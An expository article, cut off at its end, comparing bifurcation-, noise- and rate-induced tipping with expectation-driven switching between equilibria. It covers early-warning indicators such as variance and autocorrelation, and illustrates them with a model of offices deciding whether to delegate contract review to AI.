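# Expectation-driven switching between equilibria, compared with bifurcation, noise-induced and rate-induced tipping

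## Stable states, coordination and the idea of an advance warning

Tipping is a large, hard-to-reverse change of state with a small or gradual cause. Ecologists and climate scientists use the word for events such as the collapse of an overfished population or an abrupt shift in ocean circulation. They distinguish three mechanisms: a slowly changing condition crosses a threshold, a random shock knocks the system out of a stable state, or conditions change faster than the system can follow. Human societies can also change abruptly when people leave one settled pattern of behaviour for another because they come to expect that everyone else will. This is an expectation-driven switch between what economists call equilibria, patterns in which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone.

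Expectation-driven switching and the three kinds of tipping can all look like a long quiet period followed by a fast change. They may differ in whether there are any warning signs beforehand. Most statistical methods for anticipating tipping check whether a system is recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers developed the theory behind these methods for thresholds, not for changes in people's expectations.

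### A ball in a valley

The state of a system, such as the number of fish in a lake, is like the position of a ball in a valley. The valley floor is a stable state, because the ball rolls back to it after a small push. The speed of that return is the recovery rate. The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the ball returns to this valley floor, and it ends at the hilltop that separates this valley from the next. A push that carries the ball over the hilltop leaves it in the other valley after the pushing ends, which is why tipping is hard to undo.

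When outside conditions such as fishing pressure change, the valley can become shallower or deeper, narrower or wider. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, point out that a system far from a threshold is resilient in two ways. Its basin is large, so only a big push can dislodge it, and it recovers quickly from small pushes. Both kinds of resilience decline near a threshold, usually together in the models they review, but they are separate properties. The size of the basin determines how large a shock the system can survive, while the recovery rate depends only on the slope close to the valley floor. Using the recovery rate to judge the size of the basin therefore assumes that the two are linked.

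The threefold classification of tipping comes from Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*. By an open system they mean one with an outside input that can vary over time, as opposed to a closed one whose future depends only on its present state. Their categories, translated into valleys, are these:

- Bifurcation-induced tipping happens when a changing condition removes the stable state, so that the valley flattens out beneath the ball.
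- Noise-induced tipping happens when random shocks drive the ball over the hilltop although the valley is still there.
- Rate-induced tipping happens when the valley moves sideways too fast for the ball to keep up with it.

The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, illustrates the valley that vanishes with a collapse of the Atlantic's overturning circulation under gradual warming. Its example of a ball knocked out of an unchanged valley is a run of droughts that kills off the Amazon rainforest.

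Ashwin and colleagues showed that each mechanism can cause tipping by itself. They tipped one simple model of the Earth's heat balance by steadily reducing the sunlight, then by adding random fluctuations, then by changing the planet's reflectivity too quickly. Real systems may combine the mechanisms. Although changing a condition too quickly can cause tipping, moving it quickly through a dangerous range may avoid tipping that a slower passage would have caused.

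They also suggested applying the scheme to economics and the social sciences. The picture of a ball rolling downhill fits less well there, because a person deciding whether to abandon an established practice may want to know what other people are about to do.

### Choices that depend on other people's choices

After a stick injured the brain of the hockey player Teddy Green in 1969, another player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to play without a helmet and that he did so because everyone else did. Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with this story. He studied either-or choices whose payoffs depend on how many others choose each way, and he distinguished two situations that are easily confused.

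In one of them, each person has a dominant choice, an option that is best whatever the others do. If a new drill saves a carpenter an hour a day, the carpenter gains by buying it whether or not others do. A whole trade could change its tools within a year for this reason, even if no carpenter had any belief about what the others would do.

The other situation has two equilibria. In Schelling's example, someone may prefer to carry a visible weapon if everybody else does, and to go unarmed if nobody else does. Either pattern, once established, sustains itself. People can therefore stay stuck in the worse one because nobody will go first without some confidence that enough others will follow. Schelling noted that getting out may require no coercion. Where people choose once and for all, it can be enough that everyone comes to expect everyone else to choose the better option, since nobody then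 has a reason to choose otherwise.

Such cases depend on strategic complementarity, which means that a choice benefits an actor more when more of the others make it. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, analysed it in general terms for choices of degree, such as how hard to work, where it means that each person's best level of effort rises with the effort of the others. They proved that several equilibria in which everyone acts alike cannot exist without complementarity, but that complementarity does not guarantee them. Somewhere along the scale, each person's best response must also rise at least one for one with everyone else's effort. If each person would always add only four hours when everyone else adds ten, each round of increases is smaller than the last, and the group settles at a single level of effort.

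The same caution applies to either-or choices. Some complementarity is common, since most tools are a little more useful when other people have them, but there can be two equilibria only if other people's behaviour can turn a loss into a gain.

Cooper and John call it a coordination failure when a group is in the less active of two equilibria even though everyone would prefer the more active one. Each person is still choosing correctly, given what the others are doing.

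Both situations can occur in a single queue outside a bank. In a model by Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, some depositors are impatient and need their money at once, so withdrawing is their dominant choice. The patient depositors get a payoff of zero from withdrawing and *r* − ℓ from leaving their money in, where *r* is the return on the bank's investment (between 0 and 1) and ℓ is the share of patient depositors who withdraw. If *r* = 0.6, leaving the money in is worth 0.6 when no other patient depositor withdraws and −0.4 when they all do. So the same bank, with the same investment, has one equilibrium in which the patient depositors stay and another in which they withdraw. Someone who only counted withdrawals could not tell which customers needed cash and which had come because of the queue.

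### Looking at today's payoff or at tomorrow's

If two equilibria exist, which one do people reach? Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, found economists divided into two camps on this.

The older answer goes back to the economist Alfred Marshall, who supposed that workers and capital drift towards whatever currently earns the most. Such actors are backward-looking because they respond to present payoffs, which past choices have produced. Krugman illustrates the result with two industries. One pays a wage of 1 however many people work in it. The other becomes more productive as it grows, and pays less than 1 when it is nearly empty and more than 1 when it employs everyone. At some size in between, the two wages are equal. If the second industry starts above that size, it grows until it employs the entire workforce, but if it starts below, it shrinks until it has no workers. History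 therefore determines the outcome, and the ball in the valley is a fair picture of the process.

Krugman thought this was a good first approximation, but he saw a flaw in it. Workers presumably move slowly because moving is costly, which makes a move an investment. Workers deciding whether to move will therefore care about wages over the coming years as well as this week's. Those future wages depend on where other workers go, which depends on what they expect. Expectations therefore matter even under an assumption meant to make history decisive.

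Actors are forward-looking if their beliefs about later payoffs affect the choices they make now, even if they are unwise or poorly informed. This is enough to make self-fulfilling prophecies possible. If moving between industries cost nothing, everyone would go at once to whichever industry they expected the others to choose, regardless of where they started. If moving has some cost, both history and expectations can matter, and how much each matters depends on features of the economy that can in principle be measured.

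### Offices that could delegate a task to AI

All of these mechanisms can be compared in one small model. It is a linear version of the model in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings* (Frankel and Pauzner, 2000), where workers choose between two sectors of an economy. Here, each office must decide whether to delegate a task, such as the first review of contracts, to an AI system.

| Symbol | Meaning | For the offices |
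|---|---|---|
| *x* | Share of actors who have switched, from 0 to 1 | Share of offices that leave the task to AI |
| *z* | Outside advantage of switching | Savings on staff, less the cost of the system and its errors, for an office that delegates alone |
| *b* | Strength of complementarity | Extra gain once all the others delegate as well |
| *δ* | Rate at which actors can revise | 0.5 a year if an office reconsiders every two years on average |
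| *θ* | Discount rate | How steeply an office marks down later gains |

At any moment, an office that delegates is better off than one that does not by

*z* + *bx*.

The term *bx* might reflect clients who adapt their documents to machine review, or a growing supply of staff who know how to check the results. Offices sign contracts and train people, so they can revise their decisions only occasionally, at random times. An office that decides today keeps that decision until its next chance to revise. It therefore gives a gain *t* years ahead the weight e^(−(*θ*+*δ*)*t*), where e^(−*θt*) is ordinary discounting and e^(−*δt*) is the probability that no chance to revise has come by then.

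Suppose for now that *z* stays constant. If *z* is above 0, delegating is dominant, since an office profits from it even if no other office delegates. If *z* is below −*b*, keeping the task in-house is dominant, since delegating loses money even if every office does it. Between these values there are two equilibria, one in which all offices delegate and one in which none do. Frankel and Pauzner call the extremes dominance regions, and these regions matter in their theory even when conditions are far from them.

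With *b* = 1 and *z* = −0.4, an office that delegates alone loses 0.4, and one that delegates along with everybody else gains 0.6. These are the patient depositors' payoffs, with delegating in place of leaving money in the bank. Present gains and losses balance where *z* + *bx* = 0, here at *x* = 0.4. Frankel and Pauzner call the set of such points the myopic indifference line. If offices are backward-looking, the line works exactly like the hilltop. Delegation dies out from a share of 30 per cent and spreads to everyone from 50 per cent. Cheaper or better AI raises *z*. At *z* = −0.1 the hilltop is at 10 per cent, and the basin of the old practice is a quarter as wide as before.

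Now suppose the offices look ahead, with *z* back at −0.4 and a share of 35 per cent. An office that delegates today loses a little at first. If it expects the others to delegate as their own chances come round, it also expects the share to pass 40 per cent soon, so that delegating brings a gain for most of the time it is committed. If it expects the others to retreat, it should keep the task. The present share and costs no longer determine which way the offices move. Frankel and Pauzner show that as *θ* grows relative to *δ*, because offices discount the future more heavily or wait longer for a chance to revise, they come closer to acting on today's payoff alone.

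The size of *b* for real AI systems has to be measured, and it probably varies a good deal between tools. In *The partial adoption trap* (2026), a mathematical model of doctors who adopt AI, the influence of colleagues reinforces whichever pattern of use already prevails. This influence vanishes for AI that solves a single isolated problem and is strongest for AI that changes the whole system of care. The result comes from a model, not from hospital data, but it is a plausible guide. An office that buys a transcription tool has little reason to ask what other offices do, so *b* is close to zero and the choice depends on *z* alone. Other offices' choices matter much more to an office that rebuilds its dealings with clients and courts around AI, so *b* is larger.

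A large *b* also doesn't make universal delegation a good outcome. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats reliance on AI as a problem of critical mass and lock-in, and argues that several causes of lock-in together lead to equilibria worse than others available. It builds on the economist Brian Arthur's finding that an inferior product can become the better one to choose once enough people use it.

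### What a warning would have to detect

Scheffer and colleagues observe that the state of a system may hardly change before it tips, so watching *x*, the share of offices that delegate, may not give advance warning of a switch. They recommend watching the system's response to small disturbances instead. Near a bifurcation threshold, the rate of recovery falls towards zero (critical slowing down), which makes random fluctuations larger and more persistent. When they simulated a harvested population under random disturbance, its standard deviation rose from 0.016 far from the threshold to 0.091 close to it, and the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90.

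For the offices, a disturbance might be a few firms trying the AI system for a season and then giving it up. An analyst could record how long the share of offices using it takes to fall back, and whether it takes longer each year. Ashwin and colleagues saw no general reason for this kind of test to work before noise-induced or rate-induced tipping, since neither involves a loss of stability beforehand. An expectation-driven switch is harder to classify. The costs, the technology and the present share can all stay the same while offices change what they expect of one another, so it is unclear whether anything measurable would change before they switched.

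## Bifurcation-induced tipping and why recovery slows before it

The test that times how quickly offices return to their old practice after a disturbance is based on the mathematics of the fold, the standard model of bifurcation-induced tipping. A fold is the value of an outside condition at which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear.

### A stable state that meets its own boundary

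The simplest equation with a fold is

dx/dt = μ − x²,

where x is the state of any system, not only a share of offices, and μ is an outside condition that changes slowly. The state stops changing where x² = μ. As long as μ is positive, this happens at two points, √μ and −√μ. Slightly above √μ the state falls and slightly below it the state rises, so √μ is the valley floor. The other point, −√μ, is the hilltop. From just above it the state climbs back to √μ, and from just below it the state runs away downwards. As μ falls, the two points move towards each other, and they meet when μ = 0. Below that value x falls from every starting point, until some other stable state that the equation leaves out catches it.

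To find the recovery rate, place the state a small distance y from the valley floor, so that x = √μ + y. Then

dy/dt = μ − (√μ + y)² = −2√μ·y − y².

When y is small, y² is negligible, and the disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2√μ·t). The recovery rate is therefore 2√μ, which goes to zero at the fold. This happens because the push on x is zero at both the valley floor and the hilltop, so it has to flatten out as the two points merge.

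The distance from valley floor to hilltop also happens to be 2√μ. In this equation, then, slow recovery does reveal a small basin.

Nearly every system that loses a stable state at a fold behaves like this equation close to the fold, after a suitable change of variables. *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2016) uses its mirror image for that reason. Because of the square root, most of the slowing comes late. When μ has gone three quarters of the way from 1 to the fold, the recovery rate has only halved.

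### From slow recovery to variance and autocorrelation

Small random shocks constantly hit most systems, and they make the slowing visible without a deliberate disturbance. If κ is the recovery rate 2√μ and σ is the strength of the shocks, then in each unit of time the shocks add σ² to the variance of y, while recovery removes 2κ times the current variance. The two balance when the variance is σ²/(2κ), or σ²/(4√μ).

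Autocorrelation measures how closely the state resembles its recent past. After an interval Δt, a fraction e^(−κΔt) of the present deviation remains, and the rest is new noise. That fraction is the autocorrelation, which here equals e^(−2√μ·Δt). *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) gives the same two results for any stable state, in terms of its recovery rate.

| μ | Stable state | Recovery rate | Variance | Autocorrelation at Δt = 0.5 |
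|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5σ² | 0.61 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.25σ² | 0.82 |

Between the first row and the last, recovery becomes five times slower and the variance five times larger. It helps to track both the variance and the autocorrelation, because σ appears only in the variance. Stronger shocks therefore raise only the variance, whereas an approaching fold raises both.

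*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews laboratory experiments in which variance and autocorrelation rose in yeast near a fold, and in which cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as they approached one. It also describes an experiment in which researchers pushed a whole lake towards a sudden shift by adding a predator, with a neighbouring lake as a control. The indicators there gave more than a year's warning, according to *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026). In another lake experiment, researchers stopped adding nutrients once the indicators passed preset limits, and a developing algal bloom reversed.

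Unmanipulated lakes are a harder test of early-warning indicators. Krueger and colleagues report that in five well-documented shifts, the indicators often appeared, sometimes years ahead, but agreed poorly with one another.

### What the signal requires

The derivation assumes that μ stays constant during the measurement, that shocks are weak, and that the state stays close to the valley floor. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026) point out in *From trends to optimized forecasts* that users of these methods do not always state such assumptions, and that it is often unclear how to check them.

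Drift has to be slow compared with recovery, and this condition is harder to meet near a fold because recovery slows there. If μ falls by 0.01 per unit of time, solving the equation shows that the state trails its moving equilibrium by about 0.25 per cent at μ = 1, but by about 21 per cent at μ = 0.04, where it is at 0.24 instead of 0.20. The pull back towards equilibrium is then stronger than the formula predicts, so the warning is too weak. Ritchie and Sieber found the same bias when they computed the indicators numerically. Under fast drift, variance and autocorrelation stayed below the values that the simple formulas give.

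Strong noise has the opposite effect on the indicators, because it carries the state onto the flatter ground near the hilltop. It also shortens the warning, because the system can tip before it reaches the fold. In one of Ritchie and Sieber's calculations, the condition drifted from 1 to 0.25 under fairly strong noise, and the system had about an 80 per cent chance of tipping even though it never reached the fold at 0. This was a mixture of mechanisms, since the drift weakened the stable state and the noise then pushed the system out of it. The indicators also depend on the noise being steady, because doubling σ quadruples the variance even when μ doesn't change.

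Whether a warning appears also depends on which variable is disturbed and which is measured. A system with several variables recovers at several speeds, and only one of those speeds falls to zero at a fold. Boettiger and colleagues cite a model of juveniles, adults and their predators in which variance and autocorrelation rose only if the shocks hit the juveniles, and then only in the juvenile numbers, so counting adults would have given no warning of the collapse. Identical shocks to all three groups produced no signal.

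Finally, the record must be long enough to distinguish a trend from chance, and tests of this have been discouraging. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) used three data sets: a simulated population under growing pressure (40 observations), water fleas in a laboratory tank (16) and an Antarctic ice-core record of a past glaciation (121). They fitted two models to each data set, one with constant stability and one approaching a fold. They then simulated 500 series from each fitted model and tested how well rising variance distinguished the two kinds.

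| Data set | Approaching folds that rising variance caught, at 5% false alarms | The same for a direct comparison of the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 5.4% | 100% |

A method that catches 5 per cent of real cases at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is no better than guessing. The test was also favourable, because the simulated series came from a system with a fold. The last column shows that the glaciation record contained plenty of information that the usual statistic did not capture, but Boettiger and Hastings had to assume the form of the fold in advance to extract it.

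### Forecasts, lead time and an approach that speeds up

Predicting when a system will tip requires extrapolating the trend in its recovery rate. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate is 4μ, so this square falls linearly with time if μ does, and the predicted tipping point is where the extrapolated line reaches zero.

Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, measured how well such forecasts work. Their model loses its stable state when an outside forcing reaches 2. In 1,000 simulations, the forcing rose smoothly and levelled off at either 1 or 3, with equal probability. To make a forecast at a given moment, they estimated the recovery rate from recent data, fitted a line to its square and extended the line to a fixed horizon. For each combination of moment and horizon, they compared 100 runs that tipped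 within the horizon with 100 that did not.

The forecasts were good shortly before the crossing and over short horizons. They deteriorated quickly further ahead, even though this was close to an ideal case, with one variable, weak noise and forcing that never reversed. When the forcing rose to a peak of 1.5 or 2.5 and then fell back, skill was substantially lower and could disappear. In one example, the forcing reversed just short of the fold. The recovery rate had been falling until then, so the extended line predicted tipping that did not occur.

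Adding a second variable hid the decline in recovery rate that signals an approaching fold until shortly before tipping. Far from the fold, the new variable was the slowest to recover, and its recovery rate hardly changed.

Forecasts did worst in what Ashwin and colleagues call an accelerating cascade. A slow outside change drives one system, which drives a second system that reacts 20 times faster. If the first system tips, conditions for the second suddenly change much faster. Forecasts for the second system kept some skill when the push on it was proportional to the state of the first. They were no better than random when the push came only while the first system was tipping, even though the second was also crossing a fold. Its stability showed no useful trend until the first system began to tip, and by then there was very little time left. Ashwin and colleagues suggest that melting ice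 in Greenland could affect the Atlantic's circulation in this way, because the flow of fresh water peaks while the ice is tipping.

How early a warning must come depends on what people would do with it. Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a forecast needs a fixed horizon, because a forecast of tipping at an unspecified date cannot be tested. They define the lead time as the interval between the forecast and the start of tipping, and compare it with two delays, the time to reach a decision and the time before the action takes effect. If a decision takes two years and its effects another four, a correct warning five years ahead comes too late to stop the system crossing its threshold. Longer horizons would help, but extrapolation is least reliable over them. Knowing that a tipping point is coming can also bring some of its effects forward, as in their example of financial systems.

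They measure skill by informedness, the share of real cases a method catches minus the share of other cases in which it gives a false alarm. It is 1 for a perfect method and 0 for chance. Rising variance scores 0.20 for the simulated population and practically 0 for the other two data sets, calculated from Boettiger and Hastings's figures. Du Plessis and colleagues add that tests must include systems that did not tip, because a collection of past collapses can show how often a warning came first but not how often the same warning appeared and no collapse followed.

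### Offices that respond only to today's payoff

Backward-looking offices can lose their equilibrium at a fold as well, but only if they differ from one another.

When offices are identical, with *b* = 1 and *z* below 0, any few that try delegating find that it does not pay and give it up at their next review. The share falls back at the rate *δ*, or 0.5 a year. That rate is the same at *z* = −0.4, when the hilltop is at 40 per cent, as at *z* = −0.01, when it is at 1 per cent. The basin therefore shrinks almost to nothing, and the equilibrium ends at *z* = 0, without recovery ever slowing. In a parallel from materials under strain, Krueger and colleagues describe bundles of identical fibres that can fail all at once after the first few breaks, whereas in moderately varied bundles the cascades of breakage grow as collapse approaches.

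Real offices vary. Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007), in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, analysed either-or choices among people with different tastes. In the offices' terms, each office adds its own circumstances *e* to the common advantage and delegates if *z* + *e* + *bx* is positive. Let G(*z* + *bx*) be the share of offices for which this is true. An equilibrium is a share that reproduces itself:

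*x* = G(*z* + *bx*).

Two stable equilibria can exist only if the complementarity is strong relative to the spread of tastes. For the bell-shaped logistic distribution, Gordon and colleagues put the minimum complementarity at about 2.2 standard deviations of tastes. Below that, the share changes smoothly as *z* rises and there is no fold.

Their analysis leaves open how people revise their choices. If offices review at rate *δ* and look only at the present share, then

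d*x*/d*t* = *δ*[G(*z* + *bx*) − *x*],

and the same steps as before give a recovery rate of *δ*(1 − *bg*), where *g* is the density of offices on the verge of switching. Suppose 100 extra offices delegate by accident. They tempt about 100*bg* others to follow, who tempt others in turn. While *bg* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the disturbance dies out. The equilibrium vanishes when *bg* reaches 1, which is the one-for-one response that Cooper and John identified.

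The following values are calculated from this model with *b* = 1, *δ* = 0.5 per year, and tastes that follow a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 0.18.

| *z* | Share that delegates | Recovery rate per year | Years for a disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.7% | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| −0.40 | 2.2% | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| −0.35 | 4.5% | 0.28 | 2.4 |
| −0.32 | 9.8% | 0.06 | 12 |

The low equilibrium disappears at a fold just above *z* = −0.32, and the share of offices that delegate climbs from 11 per cent to over 99 per cent. Even at *z* = −0.5, the average office would have gained from delegating if nearly all the others had done so too. Backward-looking offices stay at the low equilibrium until the fold because each compares only today's payoffs. Offices that look ahead can switch before then.

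The move is also hard to undo, since the high equilibrium persists until *z* falls below −0.68. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes this kind of hysteresis loop for a restaurant that people like better when it is full. As the price slowly rises and falls, attendance at a given price depends on whether the restaurant was crowded or empty before.

Variance is a misleading indicator here. If the offices' circumstances change at random between reviews, the resulting shocks to the share get stronger as it rises from near zero, because more offices change their minds each year. Between *z* = −0.50 and *z* = −0.35, the calculated variance of the share grows about tenfold, but slower recovery accounts for a factor of only 1.6. Year-to-year autocorrelation is a better guide, and it rises from 0.63 to 0.75.

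The speed of change may be a bigger obstacle. If cheaper and better AI raised *z* by 0.05 a year, the offices would go from *z* = −0.50 to the fold in under four years. Over that period, the time a disturbance takes to halve would lengthen from 1.5 years to more than a decade. A yearly survey would yield about four observations before the equilibrium vanished. Even with 16 observations, rising variance did no better than chance in the water-flea record.

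## Noise-induced tipping from a state that remains stable

Noise-induced tipping can occur without a fold bifurcation. Random shocks push the system out of a basin of attraction whose shape does not change, so the system can recover from small disturbances just as quickly shortly before tipping as it did long before.

### How long an escape takes to come

The fold equation dx/dt = μ − x² describes this case once it includes random shocks of strength σ. The state moves as if it were rolling down a landscape of height V(x) = x³/3 − μx. The barrier is the height of the hilltop at −√μ above the valley floor at √μ:

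V(−√μ) − V(√μ) = (4/3)μ^(3/2).

If the barrier is high compared with σ², the average wait for an escape is approximately

(π/√μ) · exp(2 × barrier/σ²).

This is a version of a formula from the physicist Hendrik Kramers. The factor π/√μ depends on how sharply the landscape curves at the valley floor and the hilltop. The exponential matters far more, because small changes in the barrier or the noise change the wait by a large factor. The following values are calculated from this formula and the indicator formulas for the fold, with μ = 1.

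| σ | Recovery rate | Variance | Average wait | Chance of escape within 100 time units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.06 | 135,000 | 0.07% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.09 | 5,200 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.16 | 200 | 39% |

Raising σ from 0.6 to 0.8 makes an escape about 25 times more likely in any short period, but the recovery rate and the autocorrelation don't change. The variance rises, but only because the shocks are stronger.

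The chance of an escape is nearly the same in every unit of time, so the average remaining wait is about the same for a system that has survived for 5,000 units as for one that has just settled.

### Recovery and escape risk near a fold

Many systems lose stability and suffer shocks at the same time. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) separate these two risks mathematically in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*. Their example, dx/dt = ε + x − x³ plus noise, has two valleys, and the left one disappears at a fold when ε reaches about 0.385. As the system nears the fold, the recovery rate in the left valley falls in proportion to the square root of the distance to the fold, while the barrier to leaving that valley falls in proportion to the distance to the power 3/2. At a quarter of the original distance, recovery is half as fast, but the barrier is an eighth as high.

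The equation dx/dt = μ − x² has the same two exponents, and they are why a modest slowdown in recovery can accompany a large rise in risk. With σ fixed at 0.6, lowering μ from 1 to 0.66 cuts the calculated wait from 5,200 to about 200, the same increase in risk as in the table, but the recovery rate only falls from 2 to 1.6.

To measure recovery, Chekroun and Lucarini exclude the escapes. One method is to simulate many copies of the system and, whenever a copy leaves the valley, restart it from the position of a randomly chosen copy that is still inside. To measure escape risk, they keep the escapes and record where each one ends up. About half the copies that reach the hilltop roll back, so counting every arrival there as a transition would roughly double the estimated risk.

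These measurements need a model or many runs. A single record that ends before the first switch contains no completed escapes, so an analyst cannot read the escape rate directly from it. The separation between the two mechanisms also breaks down very close to the fold, where the barrier is about as small as the noise and the system leaves before it has settled into the valley.

### A false alarm with no loss of stability

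Rising variance and autocorrelation do not even prove that a system is losing stability. Chekroun and Lucarini show this with a model of two variables, taken from earlier work by Troude and colleagues:

dn/dt = −1.5n + r/k

dr/dt = kn − 1.5r,

with equal, independent noise in each. The number k sets how lopsided the influence is. When k is large, n moves r strongly and r hardly moves n. The two recovery rates are 0.5 and 2.5 whatever the value of k, because the strengths of the two influences always multiply to 1. There is only one stable state, and it stays stable.

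The amplification along the way does change. At k = 100, a shock of size 1 to n pushes r up by about 27 before the disturbance fades, according to a calculation from these equations. Someone who watches only r sees large, smooth swings.

Chekroun and Lucarini simulated two long records of r. In one, k rose slowly from 1 to 100. In the other, k stayed at 1 and they lowered the 1.5 in both equations to 1.01, which actually made the system lose stability.

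| | Influence becomes lopsided | Stability falls |
|---|---|---|
| True slowest recovery rate | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 to 0.01 |
| Growth in variance | 980-fold | 8.7-fold |
| Autocorrelation between successive observations | 0.991 to 0.9997 | 0.983 to 0.9981 |
| Recovery rate estimated from both variables | 0.480 to 0.487 | 0.497 to 0.048 |

The usual indicators gave a stronger warning for the system that was in no danger. Converting the autocorrelations in the first record into a recovery rate with the one-variable formula would make the rate appear to fall from about 0.45 to 0.015.

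Fitting both variables together gave the right answer, and so did an index that compares the variance that recovery removes with the variance that shocks add. In the one-variable case the two are equal and the index is 1. Chekroun and Lucarini prove that the index cannot exceed 1 in any system that, apart from noise, moves only downhill in a landscape. A higher value therefore means that something other than slow recovery is inflating the fluctuations. The index climbed to about 230 in the first record and stayed near 0.5 in the second. Chekroun and Lucarini have tested it only on this linear model and do not yet know how it behaves in a system that jumps between valleys.

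The model is deliberately artificial, but lopsided influence is fairly common. A few prominent firms may sway hundreds of others that have little effect on them. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, go further and identify classes of systems that always produce warning signals although they have no critical transition.

### Records chosen because they ended in a jump

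Historical records raise a different problem, since researchers usually study them because something dramatic happened. In *prosecutors fallacy*, a research notebook entry, Boettiger (2012) recalls suspecting that well-known climate records might contain jumps that happened by chance, and that selecting such records might itself produce the appearance of a warning.

Boettiger and Hastings tested the idea in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012). The title refers to the courtroom error of mistaking the small chance that an innocent person would match the evidence for the chance that the accused is innocent. Du Plessis and colleagues warned against judging an indicator only by past collapses, which can lead to the same confusion.

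In one simulation study, a population shrank towards extinction once it fell below a critical size. Conditions stayed constant, so no fold was approaching and chance fluctuations caused every collapse. The researchers kept only the runs that collapsed and computed variance and autocorrelation in a sliding window half as long as the record. They scored each trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a steady rise, −1 for a steady fall and near 0 for no trend. The selected runs' scores were shifted towards positive values compared with those of all runs, so anyone who had only the collapsed runs would have seen false warnings of a fold.

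Boettiger and Hastings reported the whole distribution of scores instead of a single false-positive rate, which depends on where the analyst sets the alarm threshold. In *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, a threshold of one standard deviation produced over 50 per cent false positives, while a threshold of two produced about 10 per cent and still detected up to 65 per cent of real cases. Boettiger and Hastings found that directly fitting a model of an approaching fold was less subject to the selection bias than using the usual indicators.

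The ecologist John Drake was more hopeful, suggesting that if chance collapses have a typical pattern, it might be used to forecast them. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied with a system that cannot tip because it has only one stable state. They selected the runs that strayed unusually far from that state, and found that variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before these excursions too.

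The average wait for a large excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the excursion itself takes about as long as the return. In the fold equation with μ = 1 and σ = 0.6, the climb from near the valley floor to near the hilltop takes roughly two time units, after an average wait of 5,200. During the climb, successive steps mostly go in the same direction, which raises autocorrelation, and they carry the state far, which raises variance. The indicators therefore rise only once the escape is under way, and they also rise during a large swing that will reverse, so they can't be used to tell the two apart.

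*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes rising variance and autocorrelation in records of Northwest Atlantic cod in the decade before the stocks collapsed in the early 1990s. The review adds that researchers chose these records because they ended in a collapse. Selection may therefore explain part of the pattern, though it does not rule out a real warning signal.

### Flickering between two states

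If shocks are strong enough to push a system back and forth across the boundary between two stable states, it may enter the other state several times before it stays there. Scheffer and colleagues count this flickering as a possible early warning. Unlike slow recovery, flickering shows that a second state exists and that the system can reach it.

Flickering is easily mistaken for critical slowing down. In Chekroun and Lucarini's two-valley equation with ε = 0 and σ = 0.4, the valley floors lie at −1 and 1, and the system spends roughly 100 time units in one valley before it moves to the other. The calculated variance is 0.04 within a valley but about 1 over a record that covers both, mostly because of the distance between the valleys. The record also stays correlated for a long time, since a system in the left valley will probably still be there ten time units later. An analyst who treated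 the whole record as fluctuation around one state would conclude that recovery was about 100 times slower than it is.

Chekroun and Lucarini point out that as the barrier falls, switches become more frequent and the long memory of the record gets shorter. Someone looking for rising autocorrelation could then conclude that the danger was receding. It is better to identify the two states first and count the switches between them.

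Even so, flickering is only a partial signal, because it appears only if the system returns to its earlier state reasonably often. If the barrier to returning is much higher than the barrier to leaving, the system may cross only once. For the offices, flickering would mean that most of a profession adopted AI review, abandoned it and adopted it again, which is hard to imagine if each change requires new contracts and retraining.

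### Mistakes in a coordination game

Economists also have a theory of noise-induced tipping, in which the shocks are people's mistakes and experiments. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players usually choose the best reply to a sample of others' past actions but sometimes do something else, so society occasionally switches conventions. As mistakes become vanishingly rare, only some equilibria keep a positive share of society's time in the long run, and these are called stochastically stable. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) reduces the test for stochastic stability to comparing the easiest escape from each equilibrium, much like comparing the height of a hilltop above the valleys on either side.

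For identical offices with *b* = 1 and *z* = −0.4, the difficulty of leaving an equilibrium can be measured by the share of offices that must make a mistake in the same round. Suppose every office reviews its decision each round, chooses the better option given the share that delegated in the last round, and does the opposite by mistake 10 per cent of the time. If nobody delegates, more than 40 per cent of offices must err in the same round before delegating becomes the better option. If everyone delegates, at least 60 per cent must err before it stops being the better option. Full delegation is therefore harder to leave than to enter, and it is the stochastically stable outcome.

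With two choices, the stochastically stable equilibrium is essentially the risk-dominant one, in which every office makes the choice that is better for an office that thinks each of the others is equally likely to delegate or not. Here, that choice is to delegate whenever *z* is above −*b*/2.

How long the offices take to get there is another matter. These waits are calculated from the example, starting with no delegation.

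| Offices | Simultaneous mistakes needed | Average rounds until the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 600 |
| 20 | 9 | 17,000 |
| 50 | 21 | 270 million |
| 100 | 41 | 2 million billion |

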